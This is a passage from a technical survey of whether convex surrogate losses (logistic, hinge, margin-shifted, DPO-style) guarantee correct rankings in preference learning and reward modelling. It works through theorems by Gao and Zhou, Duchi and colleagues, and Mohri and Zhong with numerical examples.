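The logistic gaps add up exactly, apart from rounding. Each gap is the difference between two answers' log-odds of being good, so scoring every answer by its log-odds minimizes the loss on all three pairs at once. Preferences that arise in this way follow the Bradley-Terry model. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, use this property to prove that the logistic loss and the exponential loss $e^{-u}$ are consistent for two-class ranking. Their bound for the logistic loss is twice the square root of the excess loss. The argument for a single pair also applies here and gives a smaller constant, $\sqrt2$.

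The three score gaps can't all equal 1, the value that minimises the hinge loss on each pair, because the largest gap is the sum of the other two. The total hinge loss is lowest, at 104, when the 70 per cent answer is one unit ahead of the other two and those two tie. Lowering the 40 per cent answer would reduce the loss on its pair with the 50 per cent answer by 10 per unit, but raise the loss on its pair with the 70 per cent answer by 12. More data would not break the tie. Uematsu and Lee proved in 2011 that the hinge loss is inconsistent for two-class ranking, and Gao and Zhou give a simpler proof, which supplies the conditions for this example. So a negative slope at zero, which is enough for one pair, is necessary but not sufficient for a ranking.

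Gao and Zhou show that a convex loss is consistent for two-class ranking if it is differentiable, never increases and has a negative slope at zero. The hinge loss meets these conditions once it is squared or its corner is rounded off, however slightly. The plain hinge loss is also consistent when there is no noise, meaning that each item is certainly good or certainly bad. Each misordered pair then has a hinge loss of at least 1 and a logistic loss of at least $\ln 2$, so the bounds on ranking error become linear in the loss. A logistic loss of 0.005, for example, allows a ranking error of at most about 0.007.

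### When they do not

People may compare responses without rating each one separately. Duchi and colleagues studied the more general problem. Each query has a set of items, each judgement covers some pairs of those items, and the target adds a penalty for every pair that the scores put in the wrong order. In this setting, the logistic loss can fail even when the right order is obvious.

Suppose that in 100 pairwise comparisons of three responses, response 1 beats response 2 in 25, response 2 beats response 3 in one, response 1 beats response 3 in 50, and response 3 beats response 1 in 24. These proportions come from a proof by Duchi and colleagues. The best order is 1, 2, 3, which contradicts only the last 24 comparisons. The data even meet a strict low-noise condition that Duchi and colleagues define. It requires that if 1 beats 2 on balance and 2 beats 3 on balance, the net preference for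 1 over 3 must be at least the sum of the net preferences for 1 over 2 and for 2 over 3. Here the net preference for 1 over 3 is 50 − 24 = 26, which equals the sum of the other two, 25 + 1.

Minimising the logistic loss gives scores of 0.79, −2.47 and 0, which rank the responses 1, 3, 2. Response 2 lost all 25 comparisons with response 1, so lowering its score reduces the loss on those comparisons, and its one win over response 3 is not enough to keep it above response 3. Response 1 stays close to response 3 because it won their comparisons only 50 to 24. The resulting order contradicts 25 comparisons, while the best order contradicts 24, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions does not correct the mistake.

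Duchi and colleagues prove that these proportions lead to the same kind of failure for every convex loss that is bounded below and slopes downwards at zero. Neither weighting each comparison by the strength of the preference nor demanding a larger gap for stronger preferences removes the problem in general. Gao and Zhou's positive result does not contradict this, because no Bradley-Terry scores could produce these proportions. Under that model, if response 1 always beat response 2 and response 2 always beat response 3, response 1 would also always beat response 3, but here it does so in 68 per cent of comparisons.

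Duchi and colleagues also link the general problem to computational complexity. They represent preferences as a graph with an arrow from each item to every item it sometimes beats, weighted by how often it does so. The best ranking minimises the total weight of the arrows that point from lower-ranked to higher-ranked items. Finding it amounts to the feedback arc set problem, which asks for the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles, and which is NP-hard. Computers can minimise most convex functions efficiently, but a consistent convex loss that they could minimise efficiently would give an efficient solution to this NP-hard problem, which is impossible unless P = NP.

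This argument matters little in practice for preference data. Eight responses have only 40,320 possible orders, and a computer can try them all. The counterexample with three responses is more relevant, because it requires neither a long list nor a cycle in the preferences.

### Aggregating judgements first

The way out that Duchi and colleagues propose is to combine the judgements on each query before computing the loss. Let $s_{ij}$ be the average preference for item $i$ over item $j$. They use only the net preference, in the loss

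$$\sum_{i,j} \max(0,\, s_{ij} - s_{ji})\; \Phi(h_i - h_j),$$

where $h_i$ is the score of item $i$. In the example, the 24 wins of response 3 over response 1 cancel 24 of the 50 losses. What remains is 25, 1 and 26 comparisons that all agree with the order 1, 2, 3, and the loss falls as the scores spread out in that order. With a convex $\Phi$ that never increases and has a negative slope at zero, this loss is consistent whenever the averaged preferences contain no cycle.

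For alignment, the method has two drawbacks. It needs several judgements on the same pair, which preference datasets often lack, and it discards the size of the majority. Because the method drops the opposing votes, a 70 to 30 split and a 95 to 5 split both push the scores apart without limit, as a single label does. This is harmless if only the order matters, but reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the rewards.

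*On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (2010), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives a loss that avoids the first drawback. The loss is linear in the score gap, so opposing votes cancel, and a penalty on large scores keeps it from decreasing without limit. Minimizing it ranks the items by wins minus losses. In the example, these differences are 51, −24 and −27, which gives the correct order. The loss is consistent only if this ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, which can depend on how often each item was compared.

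In 2013 Duchi and colleagues tested aggregation on 10,000 queries from Microsoft's search engine, each with about 100 results. They generated between 200,000 and 1.6 million comparisons from the relevance grades and measured the rankings with NDCG, which is DCG divided by its highest possible value. The pairwise logistic loss ranked the results better than a regression on the aggregated scores when only a few comparisons were combined at a time. The regression did better when many were combined, and its advantage grew with the amount of data.

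The experiment supports their inconsistency theorem less than it may appear to. They generated the comparisons from a Bradley-Terry model, and on such data minimizing the logistic loss gives the right order if the score function can take any form. But their score function was a weighted sum of 136 features of each result. The logistic loss probably performed worse because of that restriction rather than because of the preferences.

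### Targets that no convex loss can match

In 2012, Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari, in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, removed both the assumption about P and NP and the assumption that the loss is a sum over pairs. They proved that no convex loss is calibrated, which in their setting is equivalent to being consistent, for three targets: the number of misordered pairs in a list and two search measures, average precision and expected reciprocal rank. Expected reciprocal rank assumes that the user reads down the list and stops at the first satisfactory result.

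The reason is clearest for expected reciprocal rank. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who search for "jaguar" want the car and 40 per cent want the animal. Documents 1 and 2 are about the car, document 3 is about the animal, and a document on the right subject satisfies its reader half the time. The best list puts the animal document between the two car documents, so the orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 are equally good. Scores of (3, 1, 2) produce the first order and scores of (1, 3, 2) produce the second, but their average, (2, 2, 2), is a three-way tie.

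Calauzènes and colleagues prove that a calibrated loss must be nearly minimal for both of the best orders, since a tiny change in what users want can make either one the only best order. If the loss is convex, every set of scores on the line between two nearly minimal ones is also nearly minimal. Somewhere on that line documents 1 and 2 have equal scores, so document 3 cannot be ranked between them, however the tie is broken. A convex loss can therefore be arbitrarily close to its minimum while the list is wrong.

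DCG does not have this problem, because sorting the items by their average gain gives the best order for it. Its normalised form, NDCG, also has consistent convex losses. The number of misordered pairs is the target closest to the ranking error in alignment. For this target, the counterexample of Calauzènes and colleagues contains a cycle in which, on balance, item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3 and item 3 beats item 1. That fits with the success of aggregation when there are no cycles.

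Dropping convexity also causes problems. In *On Ranking via Sorting by Estimated Expected Utility*, Usunier and Calauzènes showed in 2020 that if any convex method is consistent for a target, some form of regression is too. If no form of regression is consistent, there are data for which every consistent surrogate has bad local minima, where training can get stuck. For such data, the best score function also has to jump, even if people's preferences change smoothly from one input to the next.

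### From every function to a chosen class

All these theorems allow the score function to be any measurable function, a condition that excludes only pathological cases, and the proofs rely on this freedom. For example, to show that smooth losses are consistent for two-class ranking, Gao and Zhou change one item's score and leave the others unchanged. A neural network generally can't do that, because the same weights determine every response's score. A restriction of this kind led the logistic loss to the worse ranking in the earlier example, where every score had to be a multiple of the response's length.

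Zhong recounts experiments by Long and Servedio from 2013 in which some losses that are consistent only within a particular class performed much better than a loss that is consistent over all functions. Consistency also describes only what happens in the limit, so it doesn't quantify how well a model ranks when its loss is close to the minimum.

Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced H-consistency bounds in 2022 to deal with both problems, at first for classification. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, then brought them to ranking. Such a bound applies to a particular hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ and to every function $h$ in it, however far from the best. In the general form that Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, give, it reads

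$$R(h) - R^*(\mathcal{H}) + M(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_\Phi(h) - R_\Phi^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_\Phi(\mathcal{H})\big).$$

Here $R^*(\mathcal{H})$ and $R_\Phi^*(\mathcal{H})$ are the lowest ranking error and the lowest surrogate loss that any function in the class achieves, and $\Gamma$ is an increasing function such as $\sqrt{2t}$. The terms $M(\mathcal{H})$ and $M_\Phi(\mathcal{H})$ are the minimizability gaps for the ranking error and the surrogate loss. For the surrogate loss the definition is

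$$M_\Phi(\mathcal{H}) = \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_\Phi(h) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,y')}\Big[\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\Phi(w\,\Delta h)\big]\Big].$$

The first term is the loss of the best single function in the class over all pairs. The second is the average loss if one could choose the best function in the class separately for each pair. The difference is never negative, and it measures the extra loss from having to use one function for all pairs.

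In the length example, choosing a multiple of length separately for each pair achieves the lowest possible logistic loss, 0.611 on one pair and 0.673 on the other, for an average of 0.642. The best single multiple for both pairs has an average loss of 0.690, so the minimizability gap is 0.048. For the ranking error, the best single function has 0.45 and separate choices would have 0.35, so the gap is 0.10. With $\Gamma(t) = \sqrt{2t}$, the bound therefore allows a model that minimises the logistic loss exactly to have an excess ranking error of up to $\sqrt{2 \times 0.048} - 0.10$, or about 0.21. The actual excess is 0.10, so the bound holds but does not rule out the wrong ranking.

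In practice nobody can calculate the gap for a reward model, because the second term depends on how people would split on each pair. More training does not shrink the gap, which depends only on the class and the distribution of the data.

Minimizability gaps can remain in ranking by scores even when the class contains every function. Mao and colleagues state that the gaps vanish in that case, which is true for classification, where each input can have its own output. In the two-class example, the lowest hinge losses on the three pairs, each minimized separately, are 40, 30 and 24, for a total of 94, but the lowest total for a single set of scores is 104. The gap is 10 over 154 comparisons, or about 0.065 per comparison, with no restriction on the score function. The logistic loss has no gap on the same data, but it has one of about 0.035 in the example with responses 1, 2 and 3.

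In 2023, Mao and colleagues found a further obstacle for networks. If the weights are bounded, similar inputs get similar scores. Suppose everyone prefers the first of two responses, but the two are so alike that the network can score them at most 0.01 apart. The lowest loss the network can reach on this pair is only 0.005 below the loss of a tie. A network that scores the second response very slightly higher therefore has an excess loss of 0.005 and an excess ranking error of 1, ten times the limit for a pair that the model can fit freely. As the responses become more similar, the excess loss shrinks towards zero and the error stays at 1, so no useful bound can cover all data.

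Mao and colleagues responded by letting the ranker abstain, with a fixed penalty, on any two inputs closer together than a chosen distance $\gamma$. They then proved bounds for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer. For a linear model whose weights have a norm of at most $W$, the bound for the hinge loss divides the excess loss, together with its minimizability gap, by $W\gamma$ when that product is below 1, so the guarantee is ten times weaker at a product of 0.1 than at 1. A reward model in reinforcement learning cannot abstain because it must score every response the policy generates, and its network has many layers. Mohri and Zhong's theorem for deep networks came three years later.

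## Whether a low training loss means few misranked pairs

At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Mohri and Zhong presented a theorem about excess loss, which is the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss its class can reach. For classes that they take to include language models, no inequality that holds for all possible data can turn a small excess loss into a useful limit on the ranking error. The theorem extends one that Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved for ranking in general in *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates* (2023).

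### The theorem and its proof

The theorem makes three assumptions about the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$. Regularity means that for any prompt, any two responses and either label, some function in the class orders the pair as the label does. Equicontinuity means that for every $\epsilon > 0$ there are a prompt $x$ and two different responses $y$ and $y'$ with

$$\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} |h(x,y) - h(x,y')| < \epsilon,$$

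so that no function in the class can separate them by as much as $\epsilon$. The usual definition is stricter and limits how fast all the functions can change around a given input. Mohri and Zhong need only one troublesome pair for each $\epsilon$, and a weaker assumption makes a negative theorem stronger. Finally, the class has to contain the function $h_0$ that scores every response zero.

Suppose the general $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound given earlier holds for every $h$ in the class and every data distribution, with some non-decreasing function $\Gamma$ that is continuous at zero. Then $\Gamma(t) \ge 1$ for all $t \ge 0$. Since a ranking error never exceeds 1, such a bound is true of every model and gives no information about how well a model ranks.

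In the proof, the data consist only of the pair that equicontinuity supplies for a chosen $\epsilon$, and everyone prefers $y'$. With a single pair, both minimizability gaps are zero. By regularity, some function orders the pair correctly, so the lowest ranking error is 0. The function $h_0$ ties the two responses. Mohri and Zhong define the sign of zero as $+1$, which counts a tie as putting $y$ first, so $h_0$ has a ranking error of 1.

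The surrogate loss of $h_0$ is $\Phi(0)$. No function in the class puts $y'$ ahead by more than $\epsilon$, so none has a loss below $\Phi(\epsilon)$. The excess loss of $h_0$ is therefore at most $\Phi(0) - \Phi(\epsilon)$, and the supposed bound requires

$$1 \;\le\; \Gamma\big(\Phi(0) - \Phi(\epsilon)\big).$$

If we repeat the argument with smaller and smaller $\epsilon$, using a new pair each time, the difference on the right shrinks to zero. $\Gamma$ is continuous at zero, so $\Gamma(0) \ge 1$. It also never decreases, so it is at least 1 everywhere.

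### Two near-synonyms

Suppose two answers about the sky differ only in that one says "tiny bits of air" and the other says "tiny pieces of air", and everyone prefers "pieces". Mohri and Zhong write the logistic loss as $\log(1+e^{-\beta u})$. Since $\beta$ is already in the loss, the score for DPO is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, not multiplied by $\beta$. Let $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose no model in the class can give the two answers scores more than 0.01 apart. Tuning can then change the odds between them by at most 1 per cent.

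| Score of "pieces" minus score of "bits" | Ranking error | Logistic loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (the best possible) | 0 | 0.6926 | 0 |
| 0 | 1, if a tie counts as an error | 0.6931 | 0.0005 |
| −0.01 | 1 | 0.6936 | 0.0010 |

The excess loss is tiny because even the best loss in the class is poor. At a loss of 0.6926, the model predicts that "pieces" wins with probability 0.50025, although everyone prefers it. All the losses that the class can produce on this pair lie within 0.001 of one another, so every function in the class has a loss close to the minimum.

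The published summaries of the theorem are stronger than this. In their abstract, Mohri and Zhong write that minimising the loss "to zero" can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, and in a summary for lay readers they describe models that "cheat" by making score differences vanishingly small. But the logistic loss in the example stays near 0.69, and the score differences are small because the model class limits them, not because training shrinks them. When the preference on a pair is unanimous, shrinking a correct score difference raises the loss.

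A logistic loss that is low in absolute terms does limit the ranking error, whatever the class and the data. As in two-class ranking without noise, each misordered comparison costs at least $\ln 2$, so

$$R(h) \;\le\; \frac{R_\Phi(h)}{\ln 2}.$$

If the average loss is 0.1, at most 14.4 per cent of comparisons are misranked. This bound is the zero-margin case of an inequality that Mohri and Zhong use later in the same paper. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had already made a related observation about DPO in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. If the reference model gives the preferred response the higher probability and the loss on the pair is at most 0.6, the tuned model also gives it the higher probability.

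This inequality is less useful when people disagree. If every pair splits 84 to 16, which would match the agreement rate among the InstructGPT annotators, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.44. The inequality then guarantees only that the ranking error is at most 63 per cent, although the model's actual error is 16 per cent. Theorists remove the part of the loss that comes from disagreement by working with the excess loss, but the theorem rules out a general guarantee for that quantity.

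### How much the theorem rules out

The printed proof depends on counting a tie as a full error. When Mao and colleagues proved the corresponding result for two-class ranking in 2023, they counted a tie as half an error and got a limit of one half instead of 1. The convention matters little, because regularity also guarantees a function that ranks the pair strictly in the wrong order. Its excess loss is at most $\Phi(-\epsilon) - \Phi(\epsilon)$, as in the last row of the table, and this also shrinks to zero. Using that function instead of the zero function gives a limit of 1 under either convention.

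More importantly, the proof picks the bad pair after fixing the tolerance $\epsilon$. For any one pair, a small enough excess loss still guarantees the right order. In the example, any excess loss below 0.0005 is enough, and if the class could separate the answers by only 0.001, any below 0.00005 would be enough. The theorem shows that no single threshold works for every pair. A model trained to the exact minimum on either pair would rank it correctly. Mohri and Zhong call the loss inconsistent, but in their example it is still consistent in the older sense, where the data stay fixed while the loss approaches its minimum.

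The proof also puts all the data on one pair. If inseparable pairs make up 2 per cent of real comparisons, misranking all of them adds at most 0.02 to the ranking error. The proof also needs the preference to be unanimous, but people who compare true near-synonyms will often split almost evenly, and the wrong order then adds little to the error. The damaging cases are texts that the network represents almost identically but that differ greatly to a reader, such as "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets", or a long calculation with and without one wrong digit.

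An experiment by Mao and colleagues gives some idea of how a trained network does on close pairs. They trained a 34-layer network with the exponential loss to order images by category number. It misranked 8.33 per cent of 10,000 test pairs, although any general bound for an equicontinuous class would allow 100 per cent. They then let the ranker abstain on pairs within a chosen distance, measured by the largest difference in any one pixel value. At a distance of 0.3 it never abstained, because no test pairs were that close. At 0.7 it abstained on about 7 per cent of pairs. Their figures imply that the network had misranked roughly 11 per cent of those pairs and 8 per cent of the rest, so close pairs were only slightly harder to rank.

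### Whether language models are equicontinuous

Equicontinuity requires a single limit on how much the output can change when the input changes slightly, and the limit must hold for every model in the class. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models satisfy this assumption because they are continuous functions, but the continuity of each model does not guarantee a shared limit. Mao and colleagues proved that such a limit exists for linear models and one-hidden-layer networks with bounded weights, and noted that it exists for any family of networks that share a cap on how fast the output can change with the input.

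Without a cap, the assumption conflicts with regularity. If a function in the class puts $y$ ahead of $y'$ by 0.001, and the class contains every multiple of that function, then some function in the class puts $y$ ahead by 1,000. Regularity guarantees a nonzero gap for every pair, so a regular class that allows such scaling is never equicontinuous. The assumption also conflicts with regularity when the set of texts is finite. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length can take only finitely many pairs as input. The largest achievable gap for each pair is above zero, so the smallest of these gaps is too, and the assumption fails for any $\epsilon$ below it.

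These arguments refute the assumption as written, but a practical version of the problem may remain, because the smallest achievable gap could be minute and training limits how far the weights move. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) also prove, in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, that for a given transformer and any $\epsilon$ there is a $\delta$ such that if two texts have the same length and last token, and differ in at most a share $\delta$ of their tokens, the transformer's next-token probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon$. The proof covers transformers whose positional encodings stay within a fixed range, which include most modern language models.

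To test this, Pasten and colleagues gave several models a row of 190 zeros and 100 variants of it, each with one digit changed. No variant changed any model's next token. An earlier paper, *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024), proves a related theorem about long sequences that differ only in a repeated last token. Under certain conditions, the internal representations of these sequences become so close that they may be indistinguishable at limited numerical precision.

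A reward model usually computes its score at the last token, so one wrong digit in a long answer may barely change the score. But the $\delta$ in the theorem depends on the particular network, and equicontinuity would require a single $\delta$ that works for all networks. The theorem is also less relevant to DPO, because the implicit reward sums a term for every token, including the digit, and a policy can give "7" and "8" very different probabilities at the same position in the same text.

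Trained models can separate near-synonyms. Mohri and Zhong tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 100 pairs of almost identical texts with the same meaning. Plain DPO reached a loss of 0.17 and an average gap, multiplied by $\beta$, of about 1.70, compared with at most 0.001 in the example above. By the $\ln 2$ inequality, the model ranked at least three quarters of those training pairs as labeled.

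Reward models often separate paraphrases more than they should. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the pairs in a standard test of reward models in 28 ways meant to preserve the meaning or the ranking. Changing a few words was enough to reverse one leading model's preference. Paraphrasing lowered a conventionally trained reward model's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points on ordinary chat pairs and 11.8 points on safety pairs. The team then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Averaged over all the alterations, its accuracy on chat pairs fell by 7.9 points, compared with 15.3 for the conventional model, but it was less accurate on the unaltered pairs (90.5 per cent against 93.6). Giving paraphrases similar scores can therefore be an advantage when people have no preference between them.

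### A guarantee when every gap is wide

Mohri and Zhong also prove two positive results. One applies to classes in which every function separates every two responses to every prompt by at least $\gamma$. For each pair, the class must also contain one function with a gap of exactly $\gamma$ and another with exactly $-\gamma$. For the logistic loss, every $h$ in such a class satisfies

$$R(h) - R^*(\mathcal{H}) + M(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta\gamma}\,\big(R_\Phi(h) - R_\Phi^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_\Phi(\mathcal{H})\big).$$

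To see why, suppose that a share $\eta$ above one half prefers the first response and that $h$ puts it second. It then trails by at least $\gamma$. Among gaps that wide in the wrong direction, a convex loss that never increases has its lowest average at exactly $-\gamma$, where it equals $\eta\,\Phi(-\gamma) + (1-\eta)\,\Phi(\gamma)$. The class also contains a function with a gap of $+\gamma$, whose average loss is $\eta\,\Phi(\gamma) + (1-\eta)\,\Phi(-\gamma)$. The excess loss of $h$ is at least the difference between these,

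$$(2\eta - 1)\,\big(\Phi(-\gamma) - \Phi(\gamma)\big).$$

The factor $2\eta - 1$ is the excess ranking error on the pair, and for the logistic loss the bracketed term equals $\beta\gamma$. Averaging over pairs gives the bound.

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 10$, an excess loss of 0.005 means an excess ranking error of at most 0.005, compared with 0.1 from the square-root bound for a pair that the model can fit freely. With $\gamma = 1$ the limit is 0.05. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the gap in the near-synonym example, it is 5, which places no restriction on the error. However, a wider gap can raise the lowest possible loss on contested pairs. With $\gamma = 30$ and the same $\beta$, it rises from 0.611 to 0.949 on the sky pair. The bound does not include this increase, because it compares $h$ only with functions subject to the same gap.

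Neural networks can hardly ever meet the condition, as Mohri and Zhong acknowledge. The everyday answer about the sky should score higher than the textbook answer when the reader is ten years old, and lower when the reader is a physics student. As the prompt changes from one to the other, the score difference has to go from at least $\gamma$ to at most $-\gamma$, and a continuous function on a connected set of inputs must pass through zero to do that. Real prompts are discrete, so the difference can jump. But if changing the prompt one word at a time always changes the difference by less than $2\gamma$, some prompt along the way must have a difference strictly between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. The exceptions Mohri and Zhong give are models whose scores ignore the prompt, decision trees, and networks whose outputs come in steps of $\gamma$.

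No working reward model, continuous or not, could satisfy the condition on all responses. The condition requires all responses to a prompt to have scores at least $\gamma$ apart, but a 32-bit number has only about four billion possible values, far fewer than the $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Mohri and Zhong therefore use losses that include a margin but do not require every function to have one.

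### A guarantee on finite data without noise

The other positive theorem restricts the data. It assumes that the distribution covers finitely many pairs, that each pair is always labelled the same way, and that the labels do not contradict one another. It also assumes that some model in the class gives every winner a higher logit (an unnormalised log-probability) than the loser, and that the class allows all the logits to be multiplied by any positive number. Scaling up that model's logits makes every gap between winner and loser arbitrarily wide, which drives the logistic loss towards zero. Once the loss is small enough, the ranking error is exactly zero.

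The conclusion also follows from counting. With $n$ equally common pairs, one misranked pair adds at least $\ln 2 / n$ to the average loss, so if the average is below that, no pair is misranked. For 10,000 pairs, the threshold is about 0.00007. The assumption about multiplying logits lets the model reach a loss this low. For a regular class, the same freedom to widen every gap rules out equicontinuity, so the negative theorem and this one describe different classes of models.

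A reward model can widen all its gaps by multiplying the weights of its last layer. Scaling is less simple for a language model, because the theorem assigns one logit to each whole response, while the network produces one for each possible token. Suppose there are two possible tokens at each step, and the winner has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the loser 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Doubling every token's logit changes these to about 0.30 and 0.35, which reverses the order. A large network may have other ways to widen the gaps, but the theorem does not provide them.

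Assuming that labels are certain is a bigger departure from practice, since annotators agree on only about 73 per cent of comparisons. A training file with one label per pair still has no contradictory labels, so a flexible enough model can meet the theorem's conditions on that file. Zero ranking error then means reproducing every label, including those that most people would reject. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) used DPO to train a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, with noise in 20 per cent of the labels. Between the fourth and eighth passes through the data, the training loss fell from 0.328 to 0.114. By the $\ln 2$ inequality, the model's scores after the eighth pass contradicted at most 16.5 per cent of the training labels. If the noise flipped a fifth of them, the model must have learned some of the flipped ones. Over the same four passes, its accuracy on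 test pairs with clean labels fell from 57.1 to 54.1 per cent.

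## What a margin repairs and which loss it favours

No working reward model can keep every two responses at least $\gamma$ apart, but a loss can penalise a model whenever it falls short. Mohri and Zhong get this effect by shifting the loss. If $u$ is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other, the margin-shifted loss is

$$\Phi_\gamma(u) = \Phi(u - \gamma).$$

With the logistic loss, $\beta = 1$ and a margin of 1, a pair that the model ranks correctly by a gap of 1 has a loss of 0.693, the same as a tie without the margin. Training therefore keeps widening the gap for pairs that are already in the right order. The margin only shifts the loss, so a convex loss stays convex. Adding a separate penalty on small gaps would not preserve convexity, because the penalty would have to peak at a tie and decrease on both sides.

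### The bound for a shifted loss

The theorem covers any hypothesis class and any non-increasing loss that is never negative and has $\Phi(-\gamma) > 0$. For every $h$ in the class,

$$R(h) - R^*(\mathcal{H}) + M(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\Phi(-\gamma)}\Big[R_{\Phi_\gamma}(h) - R^*_{\Phi_\gamma}(\mathcal{H}) + M_{\Phi_\gamma}(\mathcal{H})\Big] + A_\gamma(\mathcal{H}).$$

The left side is the excess ranking error with its minimizability gap, and the bracket is the same quantity for the shifted loss. The new term is the margin approximation gap,

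$$A_\gamma(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{C}^*_{\Phi_\gamma}(\mathcal{H})\big]}{\Phi(-\gamma)} - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{C}^*(\mathcal{H})\big],$$

where $\mathcal{C}^*_{\Phi_\gamma}$ and $\mathcal{C}^*$ are the lowest shifted loss and the lowest ranking error that the class can reach on each pair taken separately.

The proof rests on one observation. A misranked or tied pair has $u \le 0$, so its shifted loss is at least $\Phi(-\gamma)$, and therefore

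$$R(h) \;\le\; \frac{R_{\Phi_\gamma}(h)}{\Phi(-\gamma)}.$$

The best achievable losses appear in the bracket with a minus sign and in $A_\gamma$ with a plus sign, so they cancel and leave this inequality. At a margin of zero, it is the $\ln 2$ inequality for the logistic loss.

The margin helps most with confident mistakes. Suppose a model ranks 90 per cent of pairs correctly by a gap of 5 and the other 10 per cent incorrectly by a gap of 5. Without a margin, the inequality limits the ranking error to 73 per cent, because each mistake has a loss of about 5.0 and the inequality divides the average loss by only 0.69. A margin of 3 lowers the limit to 30 per cent. But for a model that ranks every pair correctly by a gap of 3, the same margin raises the limit from 7 per cent to 23 per cent.

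The negative theorem still applies when a margin is added, because the shifted logistic loss is also a continuous, non-increasing function of the gap. On the near-synonyms of the last section, where $\beta = 0.1$ and no gap exceeds 0.01, a margin of 1 gives an additive term of 0.999. An excess loss of 0.0005 still permits the wrong order, as it did without a margin. Mohri and Zhong's bound for shifted losses also holds for the ordinary logistic loss, where the margin is zero, although they call a minimum gap "mathematically necessary" in their summary for lay readers.

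### Contested pairs

The additive term is also large when people disagree. Suppose the scores are unrestricted and people split 70 to 30, as they do on the sky pair. With $\beta = 1$ and a margin of 1, the average shifted loss has a minimum of 1.105, at a gap of 1.43. Dividing by $\Phi(-1) = 1.313$ gives 0.84, and subtracting the unavoidable error of 0.30 leaves an additive term of 0.54. But ranking the pair in the wrong order adds only 0.40 to the ranking error, so the bound holds for every model and gives no information about this pair.

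| Margin | Additive term, 70 to 30 split | Additive term, 90 to 10 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Largest possible excess error | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Wider margins shrink the term, but for a convex loss it never falls below the minority's share. If a share $\eta \ge \tfrac12$ prefers the first response, the average shifted loss is at least

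$$(1-\eta)\big[\Phi(u-\gamma) + \Phi(-u-\gamma)\big] \;\ge\; 2(1-\eta)\,\Phi(-\gamma),$$

where the last step uses convexity. Dividing by $\Phi(-\gamma)$ and subtracting the unavoidable error $1-\eta$ leaves at least $1-\eta$. The largest possible excess error is $2\eta - 1$, which is smaller than $1-\eta$ whenever the majority is below two thirds. On such pairs no convex loss gives an informative bound of this kind, whatever the margin. If every pair split 84 to 16, the limit on the ranking error could never fall below 32 per cent, twice the error of a perfect model.

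The older square-root bound does better here because, for pairs that a model can fit freely, it shrinks to zero with the excess logistic loss, however contested the pairs are. A margin also distorts the scores. The gap of 1.43 corresponds to a predicted preference of 81 per cent for A instead of 70. The distortion is harmless if only the order matters, but reinforcement learning would optimise an exaggerated reward.

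### Losses with a margin built in

Adding a margin to the exponential loss changes neither the best scores nor the bound. Since $e^{-(u-\gamma)} = e^{\gamma} e^{-u}$, a margin of 2 multiplies the loss on every pair by about 7.4. The same factor appears in $\Phi(-\gamma)$, so it cancels in the bound. The logistic loss behaves in nearly the same way on pairs whose gaps far exceed the margin, because it is almost exponential there.

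By contrast, SLiC's hinge loss is $\max(0,-u)$ shifted by 1, and without the shift, a tie would minimize it on the sky pair.

Mohri and Zhong also interpret IPO's squared loss $(u-\mu)^2$ as a margin loss, with the target $\mu$ as its margin. Their theorem does not strictly cover it, because the squared loss rises again once the gap passes the target. The short inequality still holds, since a misranked pair has a loss of at least $\mu^2$. With a target of one half, the ranking error is at most four times the average loss. If the scores are unrestricted, the size of the target does not affect the bound, because doubling $\mu$ doubles the best gaps and the squares on both sides grow by the same factor.

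SimPO is a shifted logistic loss that subtracts a fixed margin from the score difference. It uses a different score, $\beta$ times the response's average log-probability per token under the policy, with no reference model.

Plain DPO has a different kind of margin, measured in the policy's own log-probabilities. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that DPO is a smooth version of a hinge loss whose target is the reference model's log-probability gap between the two responses, and that this target can be negative. In the earlier example, the reference model gave A a log-probability of −120 and B one of −115, a gap of −5. If training moves them to −118 and −116, the implicit rewards rank A first, but the policy is still about seven times as likely to produce B. The paper proposes two corrected losses that keep the target from going below zero, one of which adapts the margin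 to each pair.

All these losses push a given pair in the same direction but with different strength, as *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026) shows for a wide range of preference losses. For a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 1, adding a margin of 1 raises the size of the logistic loss's gradient with respect to the gap from 0.27 to 0.50. A margin therefore changes how strongly the loss pushes some pairs relative to others, which can change the ranking when model capacity is limited.

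### A margin that follows the meaning

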